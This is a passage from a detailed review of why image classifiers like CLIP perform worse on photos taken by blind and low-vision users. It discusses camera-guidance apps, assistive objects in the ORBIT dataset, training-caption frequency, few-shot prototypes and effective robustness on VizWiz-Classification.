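CLIP is worse at recognising assistive objects than everyday ones to begin with, but most flaws in the photos don't widen the gap. Obstruction, for example, lowers accuracy by about 7 points for assistive objects and 9 for other objects, and blur lowers it by about the same amount for both. The exception is poor light, which lowers accuracy for assistive objects by an average of 39 points across the 25 models, 16 more than for other objects.

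The 39-point estimate can't be taken literally. CLIP got everyday objects right 58.9% of the time in a similar test on ORBIT Clean, and the regression already puts assistive objects 29 points below everyday ones. Subtracting both 29 and 39 points from 58.9% gives a negative accuracy. The estimate also comes from just 205 badly lit frames of assistive objects. It is a reason to collect more such photos, but it doesn't establish that CLIP has particular trouble with badly lit assistive objects, such as a white cane in a dark room.

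### Camera guidance

An app can describe what the camera sees before the user takes the photo, or warn afterwards that the photo is poor.

*Supporting Blind Photography* (Jayant, Ji and colleagues, 2011) describes the building and testing of EasySnap, an iPhone app that is an early example of the first approach. The user first takes a picture of the object from close up and then moves back, much as the ORBIT participants did. The app tracks distinctive points from the first picture. Every three seconds it announces where they are in the frame, how much of the frame they fill and how the phone is tilted, such as "Bottom right, 60 percent, slightly angled down." After the user takes the photo, the app checks it for blur and darkness and offers a retake if it finds either.

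Six people who were blind or had low vision took 36 pairs of photos, one of each pair with guidance on framing and one without. Jayant and colleagues then asked 31 people which photo in each pair was better framed. Of the 1,116 judgements, 58% favoured the guided photo and 29% the unguided one. Viewers clearly preferred the guided photos, but there were only 36 pairs, half of which showed people. The study also measured viewers' preferences, and a recogniser may not need an object to be in the centre.

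Other systems use sounds that are quicker to follow than speech. In *Revisiting Blind Photography in the Context of Teachable Object Recognizers*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to find the object nearest the user's hand. The phone sent an image to the network three times a second. It played a tone in the left ear, the right ear or both, depending on where the object was. When the object reached the centre, the pitch rose and the phone vibrated. Nine blind participants used the system to photograph 15 products. The product was missing from only 2% of the photos taken against a plain background and 8% of those taken with other objects around. The participants tended to trust the feedback even though they had practised with an object that the network located less reliably.

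*Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes a newer prototype for blind people who sell things online. It looks for the object ten times a second and announces the object's position on a three-by-three grid. With the prototype, four blind or low-vision people placed their products an average of 46 pixels from the centre, compared with 123 with Seeing AI and 127 with the iPad's own camera app.

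The prototype finds objects with COCO-SSD, a detector trained on COCO's 80 categories. Those categories don't include white canes or Braille displays, so this kind of guidance is least likely to work for the objects CLIP also has the most trouble with. EasySnap avoids this problem because it only has to track whatever was in the first picture. Lee and colleagues reduced it by looking for the user's hand.

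Researchers have not settled whether speech or sound works better. Jayant and colleagues asked 118 blind and low-vision people which cues they would find most useful, and 55 chose spoken instructions, 29 tones and 28 vibrations. *Helping Visually Impaired Users Properly Aim a Camera* also reports a trend favouring speech over tones, including higher ratings for ease of use. That study assumed users could already point the camera in roughly the right direction and needed only small corrections. A later test of guided aiming, *An Assisted Photography Framework to Help Visually Impaired Users*, found that blind participants with guidance took photos about as good as those low-vision participants took without it.

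These studies show that guidance improves aim, but none of them compared CLIP's accuracy on guided and unguided photos, so we can't tell from them how many more objects it would recognise with guidance.

### Warnings after the photo

An immediate warning that a photo is unrecognisable can save users time, even if the app offers no other help. VizWiz users typically waited almost two minutes for a person to reply, sometimes only to learn that the photo was useless. Chiu and colleagues trained a neural network on their crowd workers' judgements to detect unrecognisable photos. It caught 75% of them, whereas random guessing would have caught about 15%. Five existing programs for rating image quality couldn't distinguish recognisable photos from unrecognisable ones.

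The system in *Feedback is Needed for Retakes* (2022) flags poor photos and gives the reason. In *Helping Visually Impaired People Take Better Quality Pictures* (2023), Mandal, Ghadiyaram and colleagues developed tools that detect blur, poor exposure and noise, but not poor framing, the most common flaw in Chiu and colleagues' data.

Only 30% of the VizWiz questions that workers judged unanswerable had an unrecognisable photo. The other photos were clear enough to recognise but didn't contain the answer. Chiu and colleagues trained another model to distinguish the two cases, so that an app could tell the user whether to retake the same view or turn the object round.

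Users of current apps still find it hard to act on the feedback. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who used AI tools to describe images. Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part of the process. The app Seeing AI beeps to help users move a product or its barcode into view. Fourteen people described this feature positively, and 27 had negative or mixed experiences. Some said slight adjustments were hard to make, or that the app required the whole object to be in view when they needed only a small part of it. Participants in *Misfitting With AI* (2024) similarly complained that the app's document mode reports which edges of the page are visible but not which way to move the phone.

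Be My AI, the AI service in the Be My Eyes app, gives advice after the user takes a photo. In the survey, 26 people liked the advice and 21 had mixed or negative views. One said it was useful to know that a photo was unclear but hard to work out whether the cause was lighting, placement or angle. Another noted that many users have been blind since birth and wrote, "you have to tell someone how to fix it." Even when a tool told them a photo wasn't good enough, only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident that they knew why.

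A user told that a photo is "blurry" may not know whether to hold the phone still, move it back or wait for it to focus. A more useful message would name the movement, such as "move the phone back a hand's width". To give that advice, the app has to detect the flaw and work out its cause, ideally while the person is still aiming. Both surveyed users and the participants in *Misfitting With AI* asked for help at that stage.

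Another option, which requires less of the photographer, is to classify a short video clip instead of a single photo. Many phones can record a second or two of video around each photo (called a Live Photo on Apple phones and a Motion Photo on Android). *Empowering Visually Impaired Individuals* (2023) reports that models classified objects more accurately from these clips than from single images. If one frame is blurred or cuts off the object, another may show it clearly, and the user doesn't have to know which. The researchers had not yet tested the method with blind users.

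## How much of the gap comes from what is photographed?

By the rough estimate above, flaws such as blur and rotation explain less than half of CLIP's 15-point accuracy gap. The objects in the photos may explain some of the rest. CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web, and few people post a picture of a liquid level indicator (a device that beeps when a cup is nearly full) or the back of a soup tin.

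### What blind people photograph

For *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020), Gurari, Zhao and colleagues had crowd workers write five captions for each of 39,181 photos from the VizWiz app. The captions describe things like a can of green beans, a packet of chili seasoning and a five-dollar bill, and 63% of the photos contain text. According to Garg and colleagues, identifying packaged foods and household goods is a widely studied use of vision-language models.

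The researchers compared the 3,000 most common words in these captions with the 3,000 most common in COCO's. The lists shared 54.4% of their words, and only 45.1% when they compared nouns alone. Frequent nouns missing from COCO's captions include "expiration", "captcha", "thermostat", "password" and "currency". Several of these suggest a need that object classifiers don't meet. Someone who photographs a thermostat, for example, probably knows it is a thermostat and wants the temperature.

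The 54.4% is hard to judge without a baseline, such as the overlap between two halves of COCO. Part of the difference may also come from instructing workers to describe whatever might matter to a blind person.

The same paper reports that VizWiz captions contain only 1% of ImageNet's categories and 11% of COCO's. The shares are 18% and 34% for SUN and Places205, two sets of scene photos. These figures are almost certainly too low, because the researchers seem to have counted only categories that ImageNet shares with COCO and that SUN shares with Places205. ImageNet and COCO have nine category names in common, which is 1% of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and 11% of COCO's 80. SUN and Places205 have 70 in common, which is 18% of SUN's 397 and 34% of Places205's 205. The few captions and words quoted in the paper already include ten COCO categories: person, car, dog, bottle, cup, banana, sandwich,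 umbrella, backpack and refrigerator. Annotators building VizWiz-Classification later found 200 ImageNet categories, 20% of the total, in VizWiz photos.

Blind users' photos show many of the objects in the standard datasets, along with a lot of packaging, print and screens that those datasets mostly lack. Different content isn't always harder for models. The captioning models that Gurari and colleagues tested scored higher on photos with text than on photos without it, perhaps because so many of the captions follow a pattern like "a box of ...".

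### CLIP's accuracy on assistive objects

ORBIT is a better dataset for testing the effect of unusual objects, because the blind and low-vision participants chose what to film. Massiceti and colleagues had three annotators sort its 486 objects. They classed 431 as everyday objects and 55 as assistive, including 42 that they judged only blind people use. Some of the sorting is odd. The published lists include "dog poo" among the things only blind people use, and "white came" (a misspelling of "white cane") and "p939411 white cane" among the everyday objects.

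For each assistive object, the researchers set up a pair of tasks:

1. CLIP saw 100 frames of the assistive object and chose among 20 names: the right one and 19 names of everyday objects.
2. CLIP then saw 100 frames of an everyday object and again chose among its name and 19 names of other everyday objects.

The 19 wrong names always came from different groups of similar objects. The researchers made five such pairs for each of the 55 assistive objects, giving 27,500 frames of each kind. Random guessing would score 5%. The table shows the average accuracy across the 25 versions of CLIP.

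| Type of object | ORBIT Clean | ORBIT Clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| Assistive | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Assistive, used only by blind people | 36.5% | 22.6% |

CLIP was 17.1 percentage points less accurate on assistive objects than on everyday ones in Clean, and 25.1 points less accurate in Clutter. For objects that only blind people use, the differences were 22.4 and 28.3 points.

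The paper's text misreports the differences in Clean as 21.1 and 25.3 points, which are the averages of Clean and Clutter. The published conference version has the same error. As a result, the text also understates how much the differences grow in Clutter, giving a further 3 to 4 points when the table shows 8.0 and 5.9.

If anything, the set-up should favour assistive objects. CLIP did not have to distinguish between kinds of cane, because the wrong names were all meant to be everyday objects. A model that associated canes only with a long, thin shape could often have picked the right name by elimination.

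Each accuracy in the paper has a margin of error of 0.1 points. That margin treats every frame and every model as separate evidence, but there were only 55 assistive objects. If the standard deviation of accuracy across objects were 30 points, the margin for a new set of 55 would be about 8 points either way. The difference in Clean would probably still appear with new objects, but its size could easily change.

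Poor photos don't explain the difference. In Clean, frames of assistive objects were rotated less often than other frames (5% compared with 17%), and were also less often poorly framed or badly lit. In the regression that held these flaws constant, objects used only by blind people still scored 29 points lower than everyday ones.

Accuracy rose for both kinds of object with larger models and larger training sets, but the difference between the two kinds stayed roughly the same. In contrast, the overall gap between web photos and blind users' photos was smaller for larger models.

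### What assistive objects add to the 15-point gap

A difference of 17 or 25 points is large for anyone who wants an app to find their cane, but it has little effect on CLIP's average accuracy because most of the things blind people photograph aren't assistive objects.

Of ORBIT's 349 distinct labels, 39 are for assistive objects, or about 11%. If CLIP recognised these as well as everyday objects, its accuracy on ORBIT would rise by about

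$$0.11 \times 17.1 \approx 1.9 \text{ points in Clean}, \qquad 0.11 \times 25.1 \approx 2.8 \text{ points in Clutter}.$$

VizWiz-Classification has no labels for assistive objects, so its accuracy wouldn't change. Average accuracy across the two datasets would rise by 1 to 1.5 points. Assistive objects therefore account for perhaps a tenth of the 15-point gap.

Nobody has measured how much of the gap the remaining, more ordinary differences in content account for, such as close-ups of packaging. VizWiz-Classification can't be used to measure this, because annotators could include a photo only if it fitted one of the 200 ImageNet categories. Photos of a captcha or an expiry date were mostly excluded, so the 15-point figure may understate the effect of content in everyday use.

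### How often captions mention assistive objects

CLIP can learn to recognize an object by name only if that name appears in its training captions. Massiceti and colleagues therefore searched the captions of three training sets (LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B). They extracted each noun with any adjectives before it, and kept the phrase if WordNet lists the noun as a physical object. They grouped ORBIT's objects, listed names for each group, and counted how many phrases contained each name. They used two names for each group of everyday objects and up to 16 for groups of assistive objects, because an early search found so few mentions of the assistive objects.

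In LAION-400M, the researchers found 425,046 mentions of everyday objects under 312 names and 18,326 mentions of assistive objects under 222 names. This averages about 1,362 mentions per everyday name and 83 per assistive name. The ratio is similar in the other two training sets, and they conclude that assistive objects occur 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones.

A look at the separate groups makes this ratio much less convincing.

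| Group | Examples of the names counted | Mentions in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses (assistive) | glass, frame, optical, eyeglass | 17,620 |
| Dog leads (assistive) | dog lead, leash | 434 |
| Canes (assistive) | white cane, guide cane | 21 |
| Braille devices (assistive) | braille display, braille reader | 4 |
| Talking-book players (assistive) | victor reader stream, talking book | 0 |
| Bags (everyday) | bag, backpack | 15,250 |
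| Face masks (everyday) | face mask, face covering | 43 |
| Skipping ropes (everyday) | skipping rope, jump rope | 7 |
| Phone chargers (everyday) | phone charger, charging cable | 2 |

The glasses group accounts for 96% of the assistive mentions, but most of these probably have nothing to do with eyesight, since the group includes phrases such as "wooden frame" and "tall glass". Without this group, only 706 assistive mentions remain, and the ratio rises from about 16 to roughly 400.

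The everyday rows show an error in the other direction, since phone chargers can't really be rarer online than white canes. The program allowed only one noun per phrase, so it would split "phone charger" into "phone" and "charger" and then find no match. It keeps "white cane" together because "white" is an adjective, but it would often miss "braille display". Most assistive objects have names of two or more words, while many everyday ones have short names like "bag", so the ratio partly reflects name length.

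The program also seems to have counted each distinct phrase once, no matter how many captions contained it. LAION-2B has 7.1 times as many noun phrases as LAION-400M but only 3.8 times as many distinct ones. Counted mentions of assistive and everyday objects grew by factors of 3.9 and 3.6, close to the growth in distinct phrases. If a million captions mention "car" with no adjective, they may have added just one to the total, which would make common objects look rarer than they are.

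Assistive objects are very probably rare in CLIP's training data, but 16 or 17 is a poor estimate of how rare. Even a perfect count of captions wouldn't show how many images contain these objects. A photo of someone with a white cane on a street may have a caption that mentions only the street. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) checked both the images and the captions of several training sets for a list of concepts. The image and caption shared none of these concepts in 5.3% of pairs in LAION-400M and 36.5% of pairs in YFCC-15M, a smaller set from Flickr.

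Words with several meanings also cause errors in caption counts. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used one language model to list synonyms for each concept and another to remove captions that used the word in a different sense, such as "tiger shark" in a count of tigers. The same filter would remove captions about the wooden frames from a count of glasses.

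### Does CLIP do worse on rare things?

For rarity to explain the results on assistive objects, CLIP has to be less accurate on rare things in general. Udandarao and colleagues found that it is. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted the training pairs in which both image and caption contained each one. Across ten CLIP models, average accuracy rose by about the same amount each time a concept became ten times as common:

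$$A(f) = a + b \log_{10} f$$

Here $f$ is the number of training pairs with the concept, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. The pattern held in a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test images, so near-copies in the training data don't fully explain it.

This formula could explain why larger training sets didn't help with assistive objects. Suppose that everyday objects are 16 times as common as assistive ones in every training set. The difference in accuracy is then

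$$b \log_{10}(16\,f) - b \log_{10} f = b \log_{10} 16 \approx 1.2\,b$$

whatever $f$ is. If accuracy rises 10 points with each tenfold increase, CLIP will be 12 points worse on assistive objects whether it learns from 400 million pairs or two billion. More data from the web raises both accuracies and leaves the difference alone. Only data with a larger share of assistive objects would reduce it.

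Another result from the same researchers fits this less well. They collected 130,000 web images of 290 concepts that are rare in all the training sets, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tested were up to 20 points less accurate on these images than on ImageNet. But among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet went with 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts. Better models therefore narrowed the gap for rare concepts in web images, but not for assistive objects in ORBIT.

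Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that CLIP's accuracy on a category depends less on how common that category is in the training data than an ordinary classifier's does, and that this dependence weakens as the training set grows. They attribute this partly to CLIP's training, which compares each image only with the captions in the current batch, so many common categories are absent at each step and can't crowd out a rare one. When they trained an ordinary classifier on a random subset of the categories at each step, it also became less biased towards common ones.

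The two findings are compatible. Udandarao and colleagues averaged over many concepts of similar frequency, which gives a straight line even if individual concepts lie far from it. Rarity may therefore predict CLIP's average performance on hundreds of rare objects but be a poor guide to its performance on a single one, such as the white cane.

ORBIT has some exceptions. The five assistive objects that CLIP recognised best include "my braille displat", "white cane" and "folded long guide cane". The five worst include a dictaphone, even though the count found ten times as many mentions of dictaphones as of Braille devices. They also include "victor reader stream", a brand of talking-book player whose name doesn't describe what it looks like, whereas "folded long guide cane" is close to a description of the picture.

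An object's name can affect recognition even when the object is common. Parashar and colleagues replaced ImageNet's label "cash machine" with "ATM", which occurs ten times as often in LAION's captions, and CLIP recognised more of the same photos. When they replaced each label in whole datasets with its most frequent synonym, accuracy rose more than it did with phrases people had carefully written by hand.

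Further evidence comes from a test without photos. Massiceti and colleagues asked DALL-E 2, an image generator that uses CLIP's embeddings, for pictures of ten assistive and ten everyday objects. It drew the right object in 18 of 80 pictures for the assistive objects and 74 of 80 for the everyday ones. For "guide cane" it produced walking sticks, and for "liquid level sensor" colourful thermometers. The researchers had picked the objects on which CLIP did best and worst, so the exact rates mean little. But blur and bad framing can't have caused these failures, since the only input was text.

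### Describing objects by colour or material

Blind people often describe their belongings by touch, saying "plastic cup" where a sighted person might say "yellow cup". Massiceti and colleagues tested whether this affects CLIP's accuracy. Their annotators gave each of 208 ORBIT objects a colour and a material, chosen from lists of 20 colours and 23 materials. CLIP then classified frames from Clean and Clutter twice, once with a colour in each of the 20 candidate object names and once with a material in each.

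The model was on average 7.1 percentage points more accurate with colours than with materials, and all 25 versions did better with colours. Colour words appear about four times as often as material words in the caption count, which the researchers give as part of the explanation.

A simpler possibility is that "yellow" rules out most of a random list of 20 household objects while "plastic" rules out only a few, because many of the objects are plastic or metal and their colours vary more. Colours would then help a person with the same task too. The material list also contains vague entries such as "patterned" and "material" itself. To separate these explanations, researchers could draw lists in which colours and materials are equally varied.

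The comparison doesn't show whether colours help or materials hurt, because the paper gives no accuracy for the same names without an adjective. It does report a score, based on cosine similarity, for how closely each wording matched the images. In Clean, the score was 24.1 for the object's name alone, 25.2 with a colour and 23.9 with a material. In Clutter, the scores were 22.8, 22.7 and 21.9. Adding a colour therefore improved the match only in Clean, where the object was by itself, and adding a material lowered it mainly in Clutter, where other things were in view. These scores cover only the right label, but accuracy also depends on how well the wrong labels match.

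This doesn't add to the 15-point gap, which Massiceti and colleagues measured with each dataset's own labels, but it does matter for apps that let people search for an object in their own words. The annotators chose the adjectives in this test, so a trial with descriptions by blind users would be more informative.

### Better descriptions and example photos

If CLIP fails on assistive objects because it hasn't learned their names, a better description should help, and replacing the name with example photos should help even more. If its image encoder can't distinguish the objects, neither change will help much.

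Massiceti and colleagues tried both. For the descriptions, they used two published methods in which a language model, here GPT-4, describes each object's appearance. CLIP's text encoder then turns these descriptions into embeddings, which replace the embedding of the object's name alone.

For the example photos, they used a method called prototypical networks. It takes K labelled images of each object, runs them through CLIP's image encoder $f$, and averages the embeddings into a prototype:

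$$c_k = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} f(x_{k,i})$$

Here $x_{k,i}$ is the $i$-th example of object $k$. The program then gives a new photo the label of the nearest prototype by straight-line distance. It doesn't use the text encoder, so labeling an object "white cane" or "object 7" makes no difference.

This is no longer zero-shot classification, because the program has labelled examples of every object on the list. The program also only has to recognise one person's cane among their other things, because ORBIT's examples will usually show the same cane that appears in the test frames. That is useful to someone who has mislaid their cane, but the program won't identify an object that nobody has photographed for it.

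The table gives accuracy in percent and differences in percentage points, averaged over the 25 versions of CLIP.

| Method | Clean: assistive | Clean: everyday | Clean: difference | Clutter: assistive | Clutter: everyday | Clutter: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 41.8 | 58.9 | 17.1 | 25.8 | 50.9 | 25.1 |
| Descriptions, method A | 48.3 | 57.0 | 8.7 | 32.1 | 50.2 | 18.1 |
| Descriptions, method B | 50.1 | 57.0 | 6.9 | 34.2 | 49.4 | 15.2 |
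| Five example images | 86.2 | 88.3 | 2.1 | 54.5 | 69.1 | 14.6 |

Method B raised accuracy on assistive objects in Clean by 8.3 points. The photos and the image encoder did not change, so the original names must have caused at least that much of the loss. The difference in accuracy between everyday and assistive objects fell from 17.1 to 6.9 points, but this slightly overstates the improvement because 1.9 points of the drop came from lower accuracy on everyday objects.

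Giving CLIP five example images nearly removed the accuracy difference between assistive and everyday objects in Clean. The difference didn't shrink mainly because both accuracies were near 100%, since the relative difference in errors also fell. CLIP made 42% more errors on assistive objects than on everyday ones with names alone, and 18% more with five examples. So the image encoder evidently represents white canes and Braille displays distinctly enough to recognise them, and the weakness is in matching images to names.

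Brahma, Roy and Biswas (2025), in *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning*, report a similar result for ordinary datasets. When they used placeholders for unavailable category names, CLIP's accuracy was 18.6% on COCO and 12.7% on a set of traffic signs. Tuning the model's inputs with an existing method, using a few labelled images per category, raised accuracy to 53.1% and 56.5%. CLIP has learned what COCO's objects look like, so a low zero-shot score can simply mean that the labels are uninformative.

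More training data seems to improve how CLIP represents assistive objects, even though it didn't reduce the zero-shot difference in accuracy between assistive and everyday objects. When models were given example images from Clean, that difference was nine to ten times as large for those trained on fewer than 100 million image-text pairs as for those trained on over a billion. It was close to zero for the models with the most training data and 40 examples per object. A developer who wants to use example photos would therefore do better to start with a model trained on a very large dataset.

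The gap between assistive objects and other objects is harder to explain in cluttered photos. Five examples raised accuracy a great deal, but assistive objects remained 14.6 points behind, and 40 examples did no better. The objects' names can't be the cause, because this method doesn't use them. Even the models trained on over a billion image-text pairs were 11 points less accurate on assistive objects. Descriptions reduced the gap almost as far as the five examples did, to 15.2 points, but accuracy on assistive objects was 34.2%, compared with 54.5% with five examples, so the gap alone is a bad way to choose between methods.

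One likely cause is that CLIP makes a single embedding of the whole frame. A folded cane takes up little of a picture of a crowded table, so the prototype will partly represent the table. Unusual combinations of objects may add to the problem. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a test of CLIP on artificial images that each combined an ImageNet object with another object. CLIP was more accurate when the two objects often occurred together in its training captions, relative to how common each was alone, with an accuracy difference of 18%. A Braille display beside a kettle would be a rare pair by this measure, but nobody has run the test on blind users' photos.

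Researchers could use ORBIT to check the first explanation, since its Clutter frames come with boxes around the objects. They could crop each frame to its box and repeat the test with five examples. If the difference fell to about 2 points, as in Clean, the surroundings would be the cause, and an app could fix much of the problem by finding the object before naming it.

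## Why does progress on ImageNet and on artificially degraded images not carry over?

A classifier that does better on ImageNet usually does better on blind users' photos too, but the two scores stay 30 to 40 points apart even for good models. Training methods that help with artificially degraded web photos carry over less well, and some make models slightly worse on real flawed photos.

### Effective robustness

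Suppose one model gets 80% of a standard test set right and 75% of a shifted one, while a second model gets 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but it loses 14 points to the shift while the first loses only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to argue that accuracy on shifted photos mixes up how good a classifier is in general with how well it copes with the shift.

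Their measure of the second is effective robustness. It takes four steps:

1. Test many models on both sets.
2. Fit a trend that predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on the standard set.
3. Look up the trend's prediction for the model of interest.
4. Subtract that prediction from the model's actual accuracy on the shifted set.

As a formula, the effective robustness of model $f$ is

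$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the trend. Taori and colleagues fitted it to 78 standard models, meaning models trained on ImageNet without any special measure against distribution shift. They converted each accuracy $a$ to $\log(a/(1-a))$ before drawing a straight line, which keeps the predictions between 0% and 100%.

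A model can beat the trend by 5 points and still be 30 points less accurate on the shifted photos than on the standard set. A training method can also make a model beat the trend while lowering its accuracy on both sets, if the drop is larger on the standard set. The paper therefore also reports relative robustness, which is the change in a model's accuracy on shifted photos when the method is applied. A useful method should beat the trend and have positive relative robustness.

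### One hundred classifiers on blind users' photos

Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, applied this idea to VizWiz-Classification, the test set they had built. They tested 100 classifiers that answer with ImageNet's categories:

- 30 standard models.
- 60 models with robustness training, such as training on altered images, or with changes to the network for the same purpose.
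- 10 models that had first learned from far more data, either 14 million photos in 21,843 categories or 940 million Instagram photos.

The average accuracy gap between ImageNet and VizWiz-Classification was 35.9 points. The best model, VOLO, fell from 87.0% to 57.2%.

A straight line through the scores that Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari published for all 100 models is

$$\text{VizWiz accuracy} \approx 0.793 \times \text{ImageNet accuracy} - 20.4$$

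For VOLO, the line predicts an accuracy of 0.793 × 87.0 − 20.4 = 48.6% on blind users' photos. The model scored 57.2%, so its effective robustness is 8.6 points. EfficientNet-B0, a small standard model, scored 76.5% on ImageNet. The line predicts 40.3% for it, but it scored 34.2%, so its effective robustness is −6.1 points.

The slope of 0.793 means that a model scoring ten points higher on ImageNet tends to score about eight points higher on blind users' photos. Among the 30 standard models alone, the slope is 0.94. Both slopes are below 1, so the gap does not close as models improve.

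The researchers report the average effective robustness of each group:

| Group | Models | Average effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30 | −1.3 points |
| Robustness training | 60 | +0.1 points |
| More training data | 10 | +3.7 points |

These averages cancel out across the 100 models, so the researchers evidently fitted their line to all of them, not just the standard ones. This matters little for the group with more data, whose average is about 3.9 points when measured against a line through the standard models only.

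Individual models vary widely around these averages, though. VOLO, a standard model, scored further above the trend line than any model with extra data, and one of the ten models with extra data fell about 2.5 points below it. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 were both trained only on ImageNet and have nearly the same ImageNet score, but ResNet-50 classified 42.9% of the blind users' photos correctly, 8.7 points more than EfficientNet-B0. For the standard models, ImageNet accuracy explains about 71% of the variation in VizWiz accuracy. Two models with the same ImageNet score can therefore perform very differently in an app for blind people, so a developer has to test both.

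Some of the variation may come from image size. VOLO took in images 512 pixels wide, while many classifiers use 224. The table lists two of the vision transformers at both 224 and 384 pixels, and the larger input added just over 4 points on blind users' photos and about as much on ImageNet. That is a better ratio than the overall trend, in which classifiers gain eight points on blind users' photos for every ten on ImageNet.

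The average of 0.1 for robustness training includes one method that helped, AdvProp. It trains a model on both ordinary images and adversarial ones, which have small changes calculated to fool the model. The table includes eight sizes of EfficientNet, each trained with and without AdvProp. All eight did better on blind users' photos with AdvProp, by 2.7 to 5.6 points, although their ImageNet accuracy rose by at most 0.8. AdvProp is therefore an exception to the researchers' conclusion that robustness training gives no benefit, which is true of the group as a whole.

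A ResNet-50 trained on images with artificial defocus blur is at the other extreme. It scored 31.9% on ImageNet and 16.2% on blind users' photos. The line predicts 4.9%, so its effective robustness is 11.3 points, the highest of all 100 models. But an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 42.9% on the same photos, so the blur-trained model has a relative robustness of −26.7 points and is the worse choice.

### The gap on clean photos

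Blur, bad framing and poor light did not cause most of the 35.9-point gap, because the average gap was still 31.6 points on photos that crowd workers rated free of flaws. On flawed photos it was 41.9.

The next table shows how much lower accuracy was on photos with each flaw than on clean ones, averaged over the 100 models.

| Flaw | Photos | Loss compared with clean photos |
|---|---|---|
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 points |
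| Blur | 2,528 | 6.0 points |
| Poor framing | 3,755 | 7.5 points |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 points |
| Rotation | 1,112 | 14.6 points |
| Obstruction | 169 | 17.5 points |

Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari warn against firm conclusions about dark, bright and obstructed photos because there are so few of them. The figure for obstruction could be off by about 7 points either way, and averaging over 100 models barely reduces this uncertainty, since all the models were tested on the same 169 photos. The losses from different flaws also overlap, because many blurred photos are badly framed too. In the regression for CLIP, which held the other flaws constant, the effect of blur on this dataset was about 1 point.

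None of the three groups handled the flaws unusually well. When the researchers compared flawed photos with clean ones from the same dataset, the models with more training data beat the trend by only 0.1 points. Any benefit from the extra data applied to blind users' photos in general, including the sharp and well-lit ones.

"Clean" is a loose label, however. Workers had rated 7,147 of the 8,900 photos, and of these, 3,949 count as clean and 5,193 as flawed. Those two counts add up to 9,142, so at least 1,995 photos, about half of the clean group, must be in both groups. The two-worker rule allows this overlap.

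How much this matters depends on how hard the doubly labelled photos are. If they are as easy as photos labelled only clean, the gap on clean photos stays at 31.6 points. If they are as hard as photos labelled only flawed, they lower the clean group's accuracy by about 10.5 points, and the gap on wholly clean photos would be about 21. Flaws would account for about 4 of the 35.9 points in the first case and roughly 15 in the second, which is less than half either way.

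Some of the remaining gap may come from the categories rather than the photos. The ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 categories, including hundreds of animals, while VizWiz-Classification has 200, most of them household objects. Taori and colleagues avoided this mismatch in their comparisons by scoring models only on the ImageNet photos whose categories also appeared in the shifted set. If models are less accurate on mugs and soap dispensers than on birds even within ImageNet, the difference in categories explains part of the 31.6 points. An easy way to check would be to score the same models on the 10,000 ImageNet validation photos of those 200 categories.

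Labelling could widen or narrow the gap. About 36% of the VizWiz photos have two or more labels, and the researchers accepted any of them, which makes the test more lenient than ImageNet, where only one label is accepted. But a model trained on ImageNet also learns that dataset's labelling habits, such as which of two objects in a photo usually gets the label, and this raises its ImageNet score while helping little on other datasets. The unequal numbers of photos per category probably don't widen the gap, because ten categories appear in 5,005 of the 8,900 photos and the standard models did better on those than on the rest.

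### What ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet add

Models lose some accuracy even on new photos of the same kind. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that models lost 11 to 14 points on *ImageNetV2*, a new test set made by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as possible. People do about equally well on the two sets, so the new photos aren't mislabelled or unrecognisable. This kind of loss could account for a fair share of the gap on clean photos from blind users.

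Progress on ImageNet carries over better to ImageNetV2 than to blind users' photos. The order of the models was almost the same on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and each point gained on ImageNet came with a gain of more than one point on ImageNetV2. In Taori and colleagues' larger test, ImageNet accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly, and extra training data made little difference. In the best case, a model also trained on 300 million Google photos lost 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the trend.

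ObjectNet is a closer match. Its makers paid crowd workers to photograph objects at home with a phone app that told them how to vary the background, rotation and viewpoint. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that performance drops by about 40–45% from ImageNet to ObjectNet. Most of the 100 classifiers did slightly worse on ObjectNet than on VizWiz-Classification, by 3.4 points on average. Sighted people's photos were therefore about as hard for these models as blind users' photos. The comparison is rough because the categories differ, but it suggests that unusual viewpoints and surroundings can cause a gap of this size without blur.

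Clutter explains part of the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet. ObjectNet photos often show several objects rather than the single one common in ImageNet photos. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, gave the classifiers only the labelled object instead of the whole scene. Accuracy rose by around 20–30% in Borji's own runs, but measured against ObjectNet's published results, the gain recovered only around 10–15% of the loss.

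Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari also measured how varied the photos of each category are. For 73 categories that occur in all four datasets, they turned each photo into an embedding and averaged the cosine distance between photos of the same category. Blind users' photos were more varied than those in ImageNet or ImageNetV2, and ObjectNet's were slightly more varied still. Photos can differ in more than image quality, since a sharp, bright, well-framed photo can still show the back of a carton from ten centimetres away.

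### Artificially degraded images

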